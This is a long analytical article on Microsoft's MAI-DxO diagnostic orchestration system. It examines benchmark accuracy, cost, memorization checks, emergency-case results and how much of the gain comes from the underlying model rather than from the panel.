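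The experiment directly supports some of this, since weaker models did gain more accuracy and o3 and o4-mini did become cheaper. The evidence about attachment to first ideas is more limited because it comes from the researchers' reading of cases where MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed. They don't state how many cases they read or report a similar review for other models. They also knew which system produced each transcript, or could have guessed it from the named doctors in the text.

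Nori and colleagues did not count how often each model, with and without the panel, settled on a diagnosis too early or overlooked a rare disease, so it is conjecture that those errors became less common in the models that gained most. Their idea that habits from later training hold models back is also a hypothesis.

The stronger models may have gained less partly because they had less room to improve. o3 alone missed 65 cases, while GPT-4o missed 154. Nori and colleagues attribute the modest gains of OpenAI's reasoning models to their high starting scores. The unconstrained panel's net gain of ten cases over o3, or 3.3 percentage points, equals about 15% of o3's errors. If GPT-4o had gained the average 11 points, that would equal about 22% of its errors, so the difference between the two models is much smaller when gains are measured as a share of errors.

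Being a reasoning model does not seem to rule out a significant gain from MAI-DxO. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, and if it was among the models compared, its gain was significant. This fits the idea that a model's starting score matters more than its type.

Weaker models may also have gained because the panel made them collect more evidence. If they usually stopped too early, instructions to list three candidate diagnoses and look for tests that separate them would lead to more tests, which could raise accuracy without improving how the models reasoned about the results. Comparing each model's spending with and without MAI-DxO would help settle this, but the text gives dollar costs under MAI-DxO only for o3. If the weaker models spent more under MAI-DxO, the finding that it saves money would apply mainly to models that were already overspending.

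The choice of development model could also matter, because the prompts may suit GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions particularly well. The significant gains in other companies' models show that the method carries over, but Claude or Gemini might have gained more if Microsoft had refined the prompts with them.

### The check on unseen cases

High scores on published cases can mislead in two ways. First, a model may reproduce a diagnosis from an article in its training data. The journal keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some may be in the training data anyway. Second, the developers' prompts may be overfitted, meaning that they suit the cases used to develop them better than new ones.

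Testing on the 56 cases that the developers held back guards against both problems. MAI-DxO with o3 solved 47 of them (83.9%) at an average cost of $5,084. The average fell to $3,991 when the system made one request at a time. The $5,084 figure suggests that the main run used the unconstrained configuration. If so, the system scored about 81.5% on the other 248 cases, slightly lower than on the held-back ones.

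Nori and colleagues conclude that memorization doesn't drive the results, and the evidence mostly supports them. If o3 had relied on remembered articles, its score should have dropped on the newer cases. But a drop could go unnoticed if those cases happened to be easier, and the doctors' scores can't rule this out because they saw only the 56 newer cases. The sample is also small, so each case is worth 1.8 percentage points and the margin of error on 83.9% is roughly ten points either way.

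According to the preprint's main text, most of the 56 newer cases were outside the models' training data, so the rest could have been in the training data of at least some models. A caption describes the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", which is too strong for the full set.

Memorization would distort the measured gain less than the scores. A model that has memorized a diagnosis can use it with or without the panel, so both scores would rise and the gap between them would, if anything, shrink. Overfitting is a bigger concern for the gain because it would help only MAI-DxO. On the 56 cases, MAI-DxO still had higher accuracy and lower costs than the baseline models, which is good evidence that its prompts weren't tailored to the development cases.

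That evidence concerns the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost, not the gain for each of the 15 models. Microsoft doesn't report separately whether Llama 4 Maverick or Claude 4 Opus gained as much on the newer cases as on the older ones. It would be hard to tell from only 56 newer cases, where an 11-point gain amounts to about six extra correct diagnoses. If MAI-DxO got eight cases right that the model alone missed, and missed two that the model alone got right, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 5% of the time.

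## What happened when the system was moved to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5?

For the *Science* version of the study, Microsoft ran its main tests with GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the preprint came out. On the 304 journal cases, GPT-5 alone was right 78.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as o3, and MAI-DxO raised this to 83.2%. Microsoft also tried GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. It was right almost 87% of the time with MAI-DxO but only about 72% without it, less often than either older model alone. On a second set of 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO made little difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

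### GPT-5 on the journal's cases

Two news reports give the fullest figures for GPT-5: Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), in Russian, and 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), in Chinese. The case counts in the table were calculated from the percentages.

| Setup, all with GPT-5 | Accuracy | Cases solved, of 304 | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt alone | 78.9% | 240 | $8,409 |
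| MAI-DxO, tightest reported budget | 79.6% | 242 | $1,303 |
| MAI-DxO, looser budget | 80.9% | 246 | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 83.2% | 253 | about $5,430 |

The unconstrained panel solved 13 more cases than GPT-5 alone and cost about 35% less. Neither report gives a p-value for the gain. By the test used in the preprint, a net gain of 13 cases would be statistically significant unless the panel missed more than about 20 cases that GPT-5 alone solved.

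On the tightest budget, MAI-DxO matched the accuracy of GPT-5 alone for less than a sixth of the cost. Loosening the budget added four correct diagnoses, at roughly $71,000 each in the benchmark's prices. Removing it added seven more, at nearly $140,000 each. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Without a budget, MAI-DxO cost more than the doctors did. Doctors who could look things up spent $4,725 a case, about $700 less than MAI-DxO. IT之家 reports Microsoft's statement that the system costs a half or even a third of what doctors do. That fits the two runs with a budget, which cost 47% and 28% of the doctors' figure, but the 83% in the headlines comes from the run without one. The 2025 announcement had a similar mismatch. Antipov concludes that the results don't support the claim that the AI always chooses the cheaper route to a diagnosis.

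Replacing o3 with GPT-5 changed very little on these cases. GPT-5 solved one more case than o3 when each worked alone, and four more when each ran the unconstrained panel. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft may have changed the Gatekeeper, the Judge or the prices between the two versions of the study. Still, these scores give no reason to think that a newer model automatically diagnoses better.

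On the benchmark's web page, Nori and colleagues divide the cases into a training set for development, a validation set and a test set, and say that published results combine the last two. Developers commonly use a validation set to choose between versions of a system, so a combined score can be slightly higher than a score on unseen cases alone. Combining the sets made no visible difference with o3, but neither news report gives a separate GPT-5 score for the newest cases.

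### The scurvy case

字母榜 describes a case from the paper that GPT-5 misdiagnosed on its own but diagnosed correctly with MAI-DxO. Over several months, the patient had fallen repeatedly and developed weak legs. The patient also bruised easily, had bleeding gums and had lost teeth.

GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, including damage to the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure. It ordered one test after another, then gave an explanation that combined several factors but missed the cause.

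MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier gastric bypass, which reduces how much food the body takes in, and a diet with hardly any fruit. Together these suggested scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to keep gums and blood vessels intact. A blood test for vitamin C confirmed the diagnosis.

Medical textbooks cover scurvy, so GPT-5 hardly lacked the information. Nerve damage explains the falls and weak legs but not the gum symptoms, and Dr. Challenger's job is to point out symptoms that a diagnosis doesn't explain. According to 字母榜, the researchers reread some of the cases and found that GPT-5, like o3, sometimes stuck to its first impression when it worked alone. GPT-5 therefore still had the weakness that Microsoft designed the panel to counter.

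The researchers chose this case, like the hand-sanitizer case, as an illustration. The panel's net gain over GPT-5 was only 13 cases in 304.

### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Сизов gives scores for two more models. The table compares the unconstrained panel with the baseline prompt on both sets of cases.

| Underlying model | Journal cases, alone | Journal cases, with MAI-DxO | Emergency cases, alone | Emergency cases, with MAI-DxO |
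|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | close to 80% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% | about 85% | about 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | not reported | not reported |

The news reports give no scores for the Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models that Microsoft also tested.

Gemini 2.5 Flash started with a low score and gained about 22 percentage points, or some 68 cases, when used with the panel. It still scored about ten points below GPT-5 working alone with a short prompt.

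The panel raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 45 cases, but lowered its cost only slightly. With GPT-5, it had saved nearly $3,000 a case and added 13 correct diagnoses. The main benefit of the same orchestration therefore shifted from lower cost to higher accuracy, so a prediction for GPT-5.5 based on the GPT-5 results would have been wrong about the kind of benefit.

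GPT-5.5's gain from the panel is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 missed about 85 cases alone and about 40 with the panel. The evidence for a real gain would be weakest if the panel corrected all 85 errors but made 40 new ones on cases GPT-5.5 had solved alone. Even then, if each change were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this favourable would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

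According to Сизов, Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. A ceiling below 100% is plausible, since a few cases may not contain enough evidence in text form and the Judge occasionally makes mistakes. But GPT-5 with the panel reached 83%, and GPT-5.5 reached almost 87%, so GPT-5 had not hit the ceiling. Approaching a ceiling may explain part of GPT-5's small gain, but not why the panel helped GPT-5.5 so much more.

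### Why did GPT-5.5 score lower than GPT-5 on its own?

With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.5 solved about 21 fewer journal cases than GPT-5, although OpenAI released it as an improvement. The news reports don't include an explanation from Microsoft, so the following is conjecture.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 21 cases. Luck would most easily produce a gap that size if the two models never failed on the same case, and even then it would happen only about once in 20 tries. Both models probably fail on the hardest cases, which leaves fewer cases on which they differ and makes the gap even less likely to be due to chance.

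GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to know less medicine, either. With the same weights, it had the highest score in the table when it used the panel. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% without the panel, above GPT-5. It can evidently work with a short prompt, and the trouble appeared only on the journal's long and misleading cases.

GPT-5.5 may have stopped investigating too soon, but it probably didn't just order too few tests, because that should have made it cheaper alone than with the panel, and it was slightly more expensive. Developers try to make newer models reach an answer in fewer steps, which is useful for most tasks but risky when the decisive clue comes late.

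It could still have spent the money on the wrong tests. With the baseline prompt, a model can order many tests at the start, read the results and commit to a diagnosis, whereas the panel has to work in small steps. A model that orders broadly and then stops would run up a high bill without ordering the test that its early results pointed to. This would explain both the low score and the high cost, but it needs checking against the transcripts.

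GPT-5.5 may also have lost marks because of how it presented its answers. A correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one counts as wrong, so if GPT-5.5 tended to list several contributing conditions on complicated cases, it would be marked wrong even when it had found the main disease. The two models may also have done different amounts of reasoning, because users can set how long some models work on a reply and Microsoft may not have used equivalent settings.

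Outside researchers could test most of these ideas. Nori and colleagues' published code includes the baseline diagnostician and uses GPT-5 by default. Someone with a licence for the journal's cases could run GPT-5.5 on them, count its tests and rounds, and repeat the run with a slightly different prompt. Antipov notes that nobody has independently repeated the study yet, and that all 15 authors work for Microsoft and own shares in it.

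Testing a second baseline prompt would be especially useful. If a few extra words, such as "order tests in small groups", raised GPT-5.5's score from 72% to 80%, about half of the panel's 15-point gain would be due to the poor baseline prompt.

### The emergency cases

The second set of cases consists of 325 patients admitted through the emergency department. Their records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research collection of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with identifying details removed.

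MAI-DxO with GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 261 of these 325 patients (80.3%), about 1.7 times the doctors' rate and the same ratio Microsoft publicized. But Сизов reports that GPT-5 alone did about as well at about the same cost. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel, again at similar cost. On these patients, the advantage over the doctors came almost entirely from the underlying model.

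The two sets of cases differ in form as well as in how rare the diseases are. A journal case is an edited article written to teach doctors, and it describes the whole investigation in detail, including the false leads. Nori and colleagues describe the MIMIC cases as "closer in form to discharge summaries", which hospitals write when a patient leaves. These are usually shorter and record mainly what the next doctor needs to know.

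A shorter record contains fewer test results, so the Gatekeeper would probably have to invent more of them. The correct answer is probably also less certain, because a discharge summary gives the conclusion of the doctors who treated the patient, whereas the journal normally prints a diagnosis confirmed by a laboratory or a tissue sample. If the doctors were wrong or vague, a better diagnosis could lose marks.

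MAI-DxO's panel added four points to GPT-5's score on the journal's cases and almost nothing on the emergency cases, although GPT-5 alone scored about the same on both (79% and close to 80%). According to Сизов, MAI-DxO helps most on difficult cases. This is plausible, because a panel has little to correct when the first idea is usually right, but the emergency cases were not clearly easier for GPT-5. Doctors' accuracy, however, was roughly twice as high on the emergency cases as on the journal cases they attempted without references.

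The kind of error may explain this better than the number of errors. In the journal's cases, a model often fails because it follows a false lead, and a procedure that makes it look for contrary evidence can correct that. In the emergency cases, more failures may come from incomplete records or doubtful reference diagnoses, which debate would not fix. Nobody has published a count of error types that would test this explanation.

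The panel gave GPT-5 almost no additional correct diagnoses on the emergency cases, and a ceiling does not explain this either. GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher on the same patients, so GPT-5 had room to improve. Changing the model gave about 15 more correct diagnoses, although a gap of that size could partly be luck.

The emergency cases provide a better check for memorization. Researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement to get the MIMIC records, so the records are less likely than journal articles to end up in a model's training data. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 of its cases. The model may have trained on some of them, so its 85% on the emergency patients is stronger evidence of diagnostic ability than its 87% on the journal's cases.

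Beth Israel Deaconess is also where Microsoft plans its first study with real patients. According to Сизов, patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. 字母榜 adds that the researchers want to find out whether it can help with triage, or deciding who needs treatment first. The emergency records came from the same hospital, so a good result there would not show that the system works equally well elsewhere. The reports also describe a comparison only with doctors. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did as well without the panel on past emergency patients, so researchers would also need to compare MAI-DxO with the bare model to show whether the panel contributes anything.

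### Can Microsoft change the model without rebuilding the system?

King and Nori presented the model-agnostic design as one of MAI-DxO's advantages. AI companies release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, and a hospital with a model-agnostic system would not have to rebuild its software each time.

The move to GPT-5.5 supports part of this. Microsoft had developed the panel mostly with GPT-4.1, a much older model, and none of the news reports mentions new prompts for GPT-5.5. If Microsoft kept the old ones, they worked very well with a model that did not exist when they were written. Switching models also takes little technical work. The benchmark's code reaches models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account, so a user can switch by naming a different model.

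Upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 lost about 21 correct diagnoses on the journal's cases with the baseline prompt, but gained about 11 with MAI-DxO. This is probably the study's best evidence for the practical value of orchestration, because it suggests that a structured procedure can make a system less sensitive to changes in a model's behavior. It is only one upgrade, though, and the next might go the other way.

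Accuracy still depended heavily on the model. With the same kind of panel, it ranged from almost 69% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to almost 87% with GPT-5.5. A hospital that wanted the best available accuracy would still have to switch models as better ones were released, and MAI-DxO would only make each switch easier.

It would also have to test the system again after every change. Nobody could have known before the experiment that GPT-5.5 would do worse than GPT-5 with a plain prompt but better with a panel, or that most of the savings would disappear. Budget settings may need new tests too, since the reports include budgeted results for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.5. Testing on published cases is fairly quick, but a study with patients takes so much longer that a new model can come out before it ends.

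The Boston study will face this problem. Сизов, 字母榜 and Antipov describe the study without naming the underlying model. If Microsoft keeps one model throughout, the system may be out of date by the time the results appear. If it upgrades partway through, the results will mix two systems that could differ in accuracy and in how many tests they order.

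## How much of the accuracy comes from the model, and how much from orchestration?

In Microsoft's tests, most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, while orchestration did more to reduce costs on difficult cases. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points, and adding MAI-DxO's panel to o3 raised it by another 3.3. This split isn't a general rule. With GPT-5.5, the panel removed more than half of the model's errors. The same improvement can also be attributed mostly to the model or mostly to the panel, depending on which change comes first.

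### Percentage points gained

With the same baseline prompt, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the journal's 304 cases and o3 solved 78.6%, a difference of 89 cases. o3 solved 10 more with the unconstrained panel, and the ensemble solved 21 more than o3 alone, a gain of 6.9 percentage points. By this measure, changing the model added about nine times as many correct diagnoses as the panel did and about four times as many as the ensemble did.

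The panel probably couldn't have closed the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A gain of 11 points, the average that Nori and colleagues report, would have brought GPT-4o to about 60%, still far below o3 with a short prompt.

Press reports on the *Science* version draw a similar conclusion from newer models. Сизов writes that the gap between weaker and stronger models was larger than the gain from orchestration. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, concludes that orchestration helps but the model's own ability matters more.

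With the short prompt, the choice of model made more difference than the panel did. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 32.5 points, while the panel raised Flash's score by about 22. When both models used the panel, GPT-5's lead shrank to 14 or 15 points, less than the panel had added to Flash.

The split depends even more on which models are compared. GPT-4o was an older model without o3's training in extended reasoning, so replacing it with o3 was a large upgrade. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added only 0.3 points with the baseline prompt, while giving GPT-5 the panel added 4.3. Comparing only o3 and GPT-5 could therefore suggest that orchestration mattered 14 times as much as the model.

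### Share of errors removed

A gain of five points means more near the top of the scale than near the bottom. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong diagnoses, but going from 40% to 45% removes only one in twelve. A second measure takes this into account:

Share of errors removed = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

For o3 with the panel, this is 3.3 / 21.4, or about 15%, after subtracting the errors the panel introduced. The table shows the formula's results for the journal's cases.

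| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o replaced by o3 | 49.3% | 78.6% | 29.3 | 58% |
| Panel added to o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 | 15% |
| Ensemble added to o3 | 78.6% | 85.5% | 6.9 | 32% |
| Panel added to GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 | 20% |
| Panel added to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 | about 42% |
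| Panel added to GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% | about 15 | about 54% |

The panel raised accuracy by the most percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It cut the largest share of errors with GPT-5.5, where its effect was close to that of replacing GPT-4o with o3.

The share of errors removed also helps test whether o3 and GPT-5 gained little only because they had little room to improve. If that were the only reason, the panel should have removed a similar share of errors from every model. The shares differed, so some models' errors must have been easier for the panel to correct.

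The 54% reduction in errors for GPT-5.5 is partly due to its unusually low score with the baseline prompt. If its baseline score had matched GPT-5's 78.9% and its score with the panel had stayed the same, the panel would have removed about 38% of its errors, still nearly twice the figure for GPT-5.

The formula also assumes that every case can be solved from the text. If 5% couldn't be, leaving them out would raise GPT-5.5's figure to about 65% and o3's to about 20%, without changing the order of the models.

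On the emergency cases, both measures give nearly zero for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Cost

On the journal's cases, switching to a more accurate model usually increased the cost. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised the average cost per case from $2,745 to $7,850, which works out to about $17,400 for each additional correct diagnosis. GPT-5 alone cost about $560 more per case than o3 alone.

With o3 and GPT-5, the panel instead cut costs by more than a third, while accuracy rose slightly. A tight budget reduced costs much further.

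Dividing the average cost by the accuracy gives the cost of each correct diagnosis, which combines the two results in one number.

| Setup | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | about $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| o3, unconstrained panel | 81.9% | $4,735 | about $5,800 |
| o3, budgeted panel | 79.9% | about $2,400 | about $3,000 |
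| o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 | about $10,700 |
| GPT-5, unconstrained panel | 83.2% | about $5,430 | about $6,500 |
| GPT-5, tightest reported budget | 79.6% | $1,303 | about $1,600 |

For a missed diagnosis, this number counts only the cost of the tests. That is why GPT-4o alone looks slightly better than o3 with the unconstrained panel, even though GPT-4o missed 154 cases and the panel missed 55. The number is more useful for comparing setups with similar accuracy, such as GPT-5 alone and GPT-5 on the tightest budget. In that comparison, orchestration cut the cost per correct diagnosis by a factor of more than six.

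Сизов cites a Microsoft spokesperson who said that orchestration helps optimise accuracy and cost together. For o3 and GPT-5 on the journal's cases, this is a good answer to the complaint that the panel adds only three or four points. It is a weaker answer for GPT-5.5, whose costs fell only slightly, and it doesn't apply to the emergency cases, where the panel saved almost nothing.

### Why the two contributions don't add up

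Moving from GPT-4o alone to o3 with the panel raised accuracy by 32.6 points. The share of that gain attributed to the model can depend heavily on whether the model is changed before or after the panel is added. Changing the model first attributes 29.3 points, or about 90% of the gain, to the model and the other 10% to orchestration.

The panel's share of an accuracy gain depends on whether it is added before or after a change of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both have scores with and without the panel. Flash with the short prompt scores 46.4%, and GPT-5 with the panel scores 83.2%, a gain of 36.8 points. If the model is changed first, GPT-5 contributes 32.5 points and the panel then contributes 4.3, about 12% of the total. If the panel is added first, it contributes about 22 points, about 60% of the total, and GPT-5 contributes the remaining 14 or 15.

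The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Here it would attribute a little under two-thirds of the gain to the model and the rest to the panel.

However, that split applies only to those two models. Accuracy rose by about 8 points from GPT-5 alone to GPT-5.5 with the panel. Switching to GPT-5.5 lowered accuracy by about 7 points with the short prompt but raised it by nearly 4 with the panel, so the new model's average contribution is about −1.5 points and the panel's is nearly 10. GPT-5.5 with the panel had the highest score of all, even though this average implies that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.

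Neither the model nor the orchestration can be scored on its own, because the panel's prompts need a model to run them and a model needs some instruction to start gathering information about a patient. The score for "o3 alone" is therefore the score for o3 with Microsoft's short prompt. A different prompt would change that score, and with it the measured gain from the panel.

The savings also depend on both the model and the orchestration. GPT-4o alone solved 49.3% of the cases at $2,745 each, while o3 with the budgeted panel solved 79.9% at about $2,400. Switching from GPT-4o to o3 without the panel would have given nearly the same accuracy but almost tripled the cost. The budget controlled the cost, but a model can follow an instruction to skip unhelpful tests only if it can tell which tests are unhelpful.

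Research on other medical AI systems has found that combining good components doesn't always produce a good system. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. They divided diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and naming the disease, and compared systems that used one model for every step with systems that used a different model for each.

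The systems with several models generally did better. But a system built from the best model for each step reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one of the best other combinations.

MAI-DxO avoids some of this risk by using one model for every role, so no model has to interpret another's notes. The panel's prompts still have to suit that model, and a model's score with the short prompt poorly predicts whether they will. Nori and colleagues cite the study by Bedi's team when they call for developers to optimise medical systems as a whole.

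### Is the baseline prompt too weak?

A weak baseline would make any orchestration look good. Giving every model the same short prompt makes sense for ranking the models, but it is less suitable for measuring the panel, which adds several things at once, including a list of candidate diseases, a limit on requests, advice about cost and a final check.

Microsoft could have found out which of these matter by adding them to the short prompt one at a time and measuring the score after each addition.

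Two of MAI-DxO's developers, Harsha Nori and Eric Horvitz, had already worked on *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether elaborate prompting still helped once reasoning models arrived. Medprompt was a method for improving GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. It showed the model similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and combined the results of several attempts.

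OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, even without such prompting techniques. Adding worked examples made its results worse. Combining several attempts still helped but took a lot of computing. The model had apparently learned in training to do much of what GPT-4 had needed a prompt for.

The panel added little to the accuracy of o3 and GPT-5, which fits this history because both are reasoning models. But GPT-5.5, which is newer than either, gained about 15 points from the panel, so the need for orchestration doesn't simply fade as models improve. Exam questions also supply the facts at the start, and a model that reasons well about a full set of facts may still need help deciding which facts to collect.

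On accuracy, the baseline prompt was clearly good enough for o3 and GPT-5, which solved nearly four in five of the journal's cases with it. The objection is more serious for GPT-5.5, whose low score may be partly due to the prompt, and most serious for cost, which the prompt didn't mention. Some of the savings would probably remain with a better baseline, since MAI-DxO also replaced tests with questions, but nobody has measured how much.

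### Should Microsoft have compared the ensemble with repeated runs?

The ensemble's 85.5% accuracy reflects both the panel and the practice of repeating the work and choosing among the answers, which any system could do.

The ensemble was 6.9 points more accurate than o3 alone. The single panel accounts for 3.3 of those points, and repeating the panel and choosing an answer accounts for the other 3.6. A fair test of the panel would give o3 the same number of attempts with the baseline prompt and the same method of choosing among them.

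Repeated attempts can help because a model's answers vary. Suppose o3 solves a particular case on a share *p* of its runs and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. If it runs three times and the majority answer wins, the chance of a correct diagnosis is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

The vote is right about 65% of the time when *p* is 60%, but only about 22% of the time when *p* is 30%. Voting therefore helps on cases the model usually solves and hurts on cases it usually gets wrong.

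Choosing the best answer on its merits can do better than a vote. On the harder case, at least one of the three runs would be right about 66% of the time, so a chooser that always recognised the right answer could be right three times as often as the vote. MAI-DxO's final panel can in principle pick an answer that only one panel gave, but the overall score doesn't show whether it often does.

The ensemble was more accurate than a single run of o3 by a statistically significant margin, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the panel and how much from repetition. Repeated runs of o3 alone might well have produced some of it.

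Repeated runs of o3 alone would probably have cost more than the MAI-DxO ensemble, which cost $7,184 a case. If Microsoft added up the tests from those runs as it did for the ensemble, the total would be at least the cost of one run, or about $7,850 a case. So even if repetition explained all of the ensemble's extra accuracy, the panel would still have reduced the cost of achieving it.

The ensemble cost about 1.5 times as much as a single unconstrained panel. Even two panels with no tests in common would have cost twice as much as one, so the ensemble's panels must have ordered many of the same tests. Much of the ensemble's advantage may therefore have come from interpreting similar evidence more than once.

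### Could an OpenAI Judge favour OpenAI models?

In the preprint, o3 graded all the diagnoses, including its own. A language model may give higher scores to answers that resemble what it would have written, which could make o3 look more accurate than it is.

Any preference the Judge has for o3's own answers should have little effect on the measured gain from orchestration. Microsoft calculated that gain by comparing o3 with and without the panel, and because o3 wrote the answers in both cases, the preference would raise both scores and mostly cancel out. Likewise, a Judge that graded Gemini or Claude too harshly would do so with or without the panel, so this would also mostly cancel out.

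The answers might still differ in form. For example, if the panel led o3 to write more specific diagnoses, the Judge might grade them higher even when the medical content was equally good. Microsoft's physicians didn't regrade any diagnoses from o3 with the baseline prompt, so their check doesn't rule this out.

Lenient grading could distort the comparison between models more, because that comparison sets o3's answers against those of GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. Physicians who checked the Judge's grades for 112 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and human doctors thought it was too lenient at most once. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate of overly lenient grades is unlikely to be above about one in ten, even if that one mistake was among MAI-DxO's 56 diagnoses. A rate that high would explain only about a third of o3's 29.3-point lead over GPT-4o.

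It could easily change the order of models with similar scores. Microsoft could check by having another company's model, or a group of outside physicians, regrade the diagnoses. That would not require new runs, because the diagnoses themselves would stay the same.

### Evidence from models without a panel

If the model supplies most of the accuracy, a strong model without MAI-DxO should also do well against doctors. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026), published in *Science* about six months before Microsoft's paper, tested this with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model older than o3. The model was given a series of diagnostic tasks without a panel like Microsoft's.

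In a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, o1 matched and often outperformed both doctors and the older GPT-4, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of real emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Beth Israel Deaconess also supplied the records for Microsoft's emergency cases.

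This supports Microsoft's finding that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did as well without the panel on emergency patients. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because Brodeur's team counted nearly correct answers and gave the model information from the patient's record, whereas in SDBench the diagnostician has to ask for it.

In one case from Brodeur's study, the patient had a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model found that history in the medical records and correctly suspected that it explained the patient's condition. In SDBench, a model would have seen the history only if it had asked the right question. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can interpret a patient's record without orchestration, but weaker evidence about whether the model would have collected the same information itself.

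In *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao and colleagues looked more closely at that earlier stage. They tested 21 models and found them weakest when a case was still open-ended. M3 Global Research, a medical market-research company, reports that the models tended to settle on a diagnosis too soon when several were possible. Rao and colleagues concluded that such models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

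A model can be at its weakest early in diagnosis and still do better than doctors, because they find that stage hard too. This result can therefore be consistent with Brodeur's study. The epocrates summary of that study for doctors, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), suggests that advanced models may give useful second opinions, especially early in care, when information is limited.

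MAI-DxO's simulated panel is meant to prevent this same error of settling on a diagnosis too soon. Rao's results make it more plausible that the panel could help on cases with many false leads, as it did with GPT-5.5, but they don't show that it is the best remedy. Developers could also train a model to keep more possibilities open, which would build some of what orchestration now adds into the model itself.

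## Could a model built only for medicine replace the general one?

MAI-DxO has run on a general-purpose model in every published test. Microsoft could replace it with one built for medicine, since the system accepts any model that can follow its instructions, but nobody has reported trying this. The leading medical language models began as general models. They still score well below frontier models on hard written questions, though they often do better at reading medical images.

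Microsoft could replace OpenAI's models with a general model of its own, but MAI-DxO would still depend on a general model. Ending that dependence would take a model that can diagnose disease but lacks most of GPT-5's other abilities.

### Three ways to build a medical model

A developer can train a model on medical text from the start, give a general model further training in medicine, or try to extract the medical part of a general model.

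Training on medical text from the start made sense when language models were small. PubMedBERT and BioGPT, for example, learned from sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research papers. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) says this training gave early models a clear advantage because their size and computing power were limited. Even these models were not purely medical, because research papers also contain ordinary English, statistics and chemistry, which a model learns along with the medicine.

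No result from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a model built only for medicine rivaling a frontier model at diagnosis. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's medical models with four other families of medical language models on written questions. At least three of those four began as general models from Meta or Mistral.

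A model trained only on medical papers may also know too little about ordinary life. Patients talk about their jobs, meals and holidays, and any of these can contain a clue to the diagnosis. The hand-sanitizer case depended partly on everyday knowledge, although a medical model might have solved it too, because toxicology papers describe such poisonings.

Further training adjusts a general model's weights using medical material. Google made its MedGemma models this way from Gemma 3, a family of general models whose weights anyone can download. For the versions that read images, only 2% of the data used to retrain the image-processing part was medical. In the next stage, which retrained the language model, the share was about 12%. Google used general data for the rest to preserve the model's other abilities.

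Sellergren and colleagues found that MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on tests of general ability, so it kept most of what Gemma 3 could do. They wanted to avoid larger losses because medical work can involve plenty of non-medical tasks, which many earlier medical models had handled badly.

Distillation transfers part of a model's ability by training a weaker model (the student) to copy the stronger one (the teacher). Google used it to train MedGemma on medical text. Gemini wrote 500,000 new exam questions, the team kept a varied 200,000, and a large teacher model answered these along with questions from existing collections. The student learned from the teacher's answers and from the scores the teacher gave each possible next word, which show how it ranked the alternatives.

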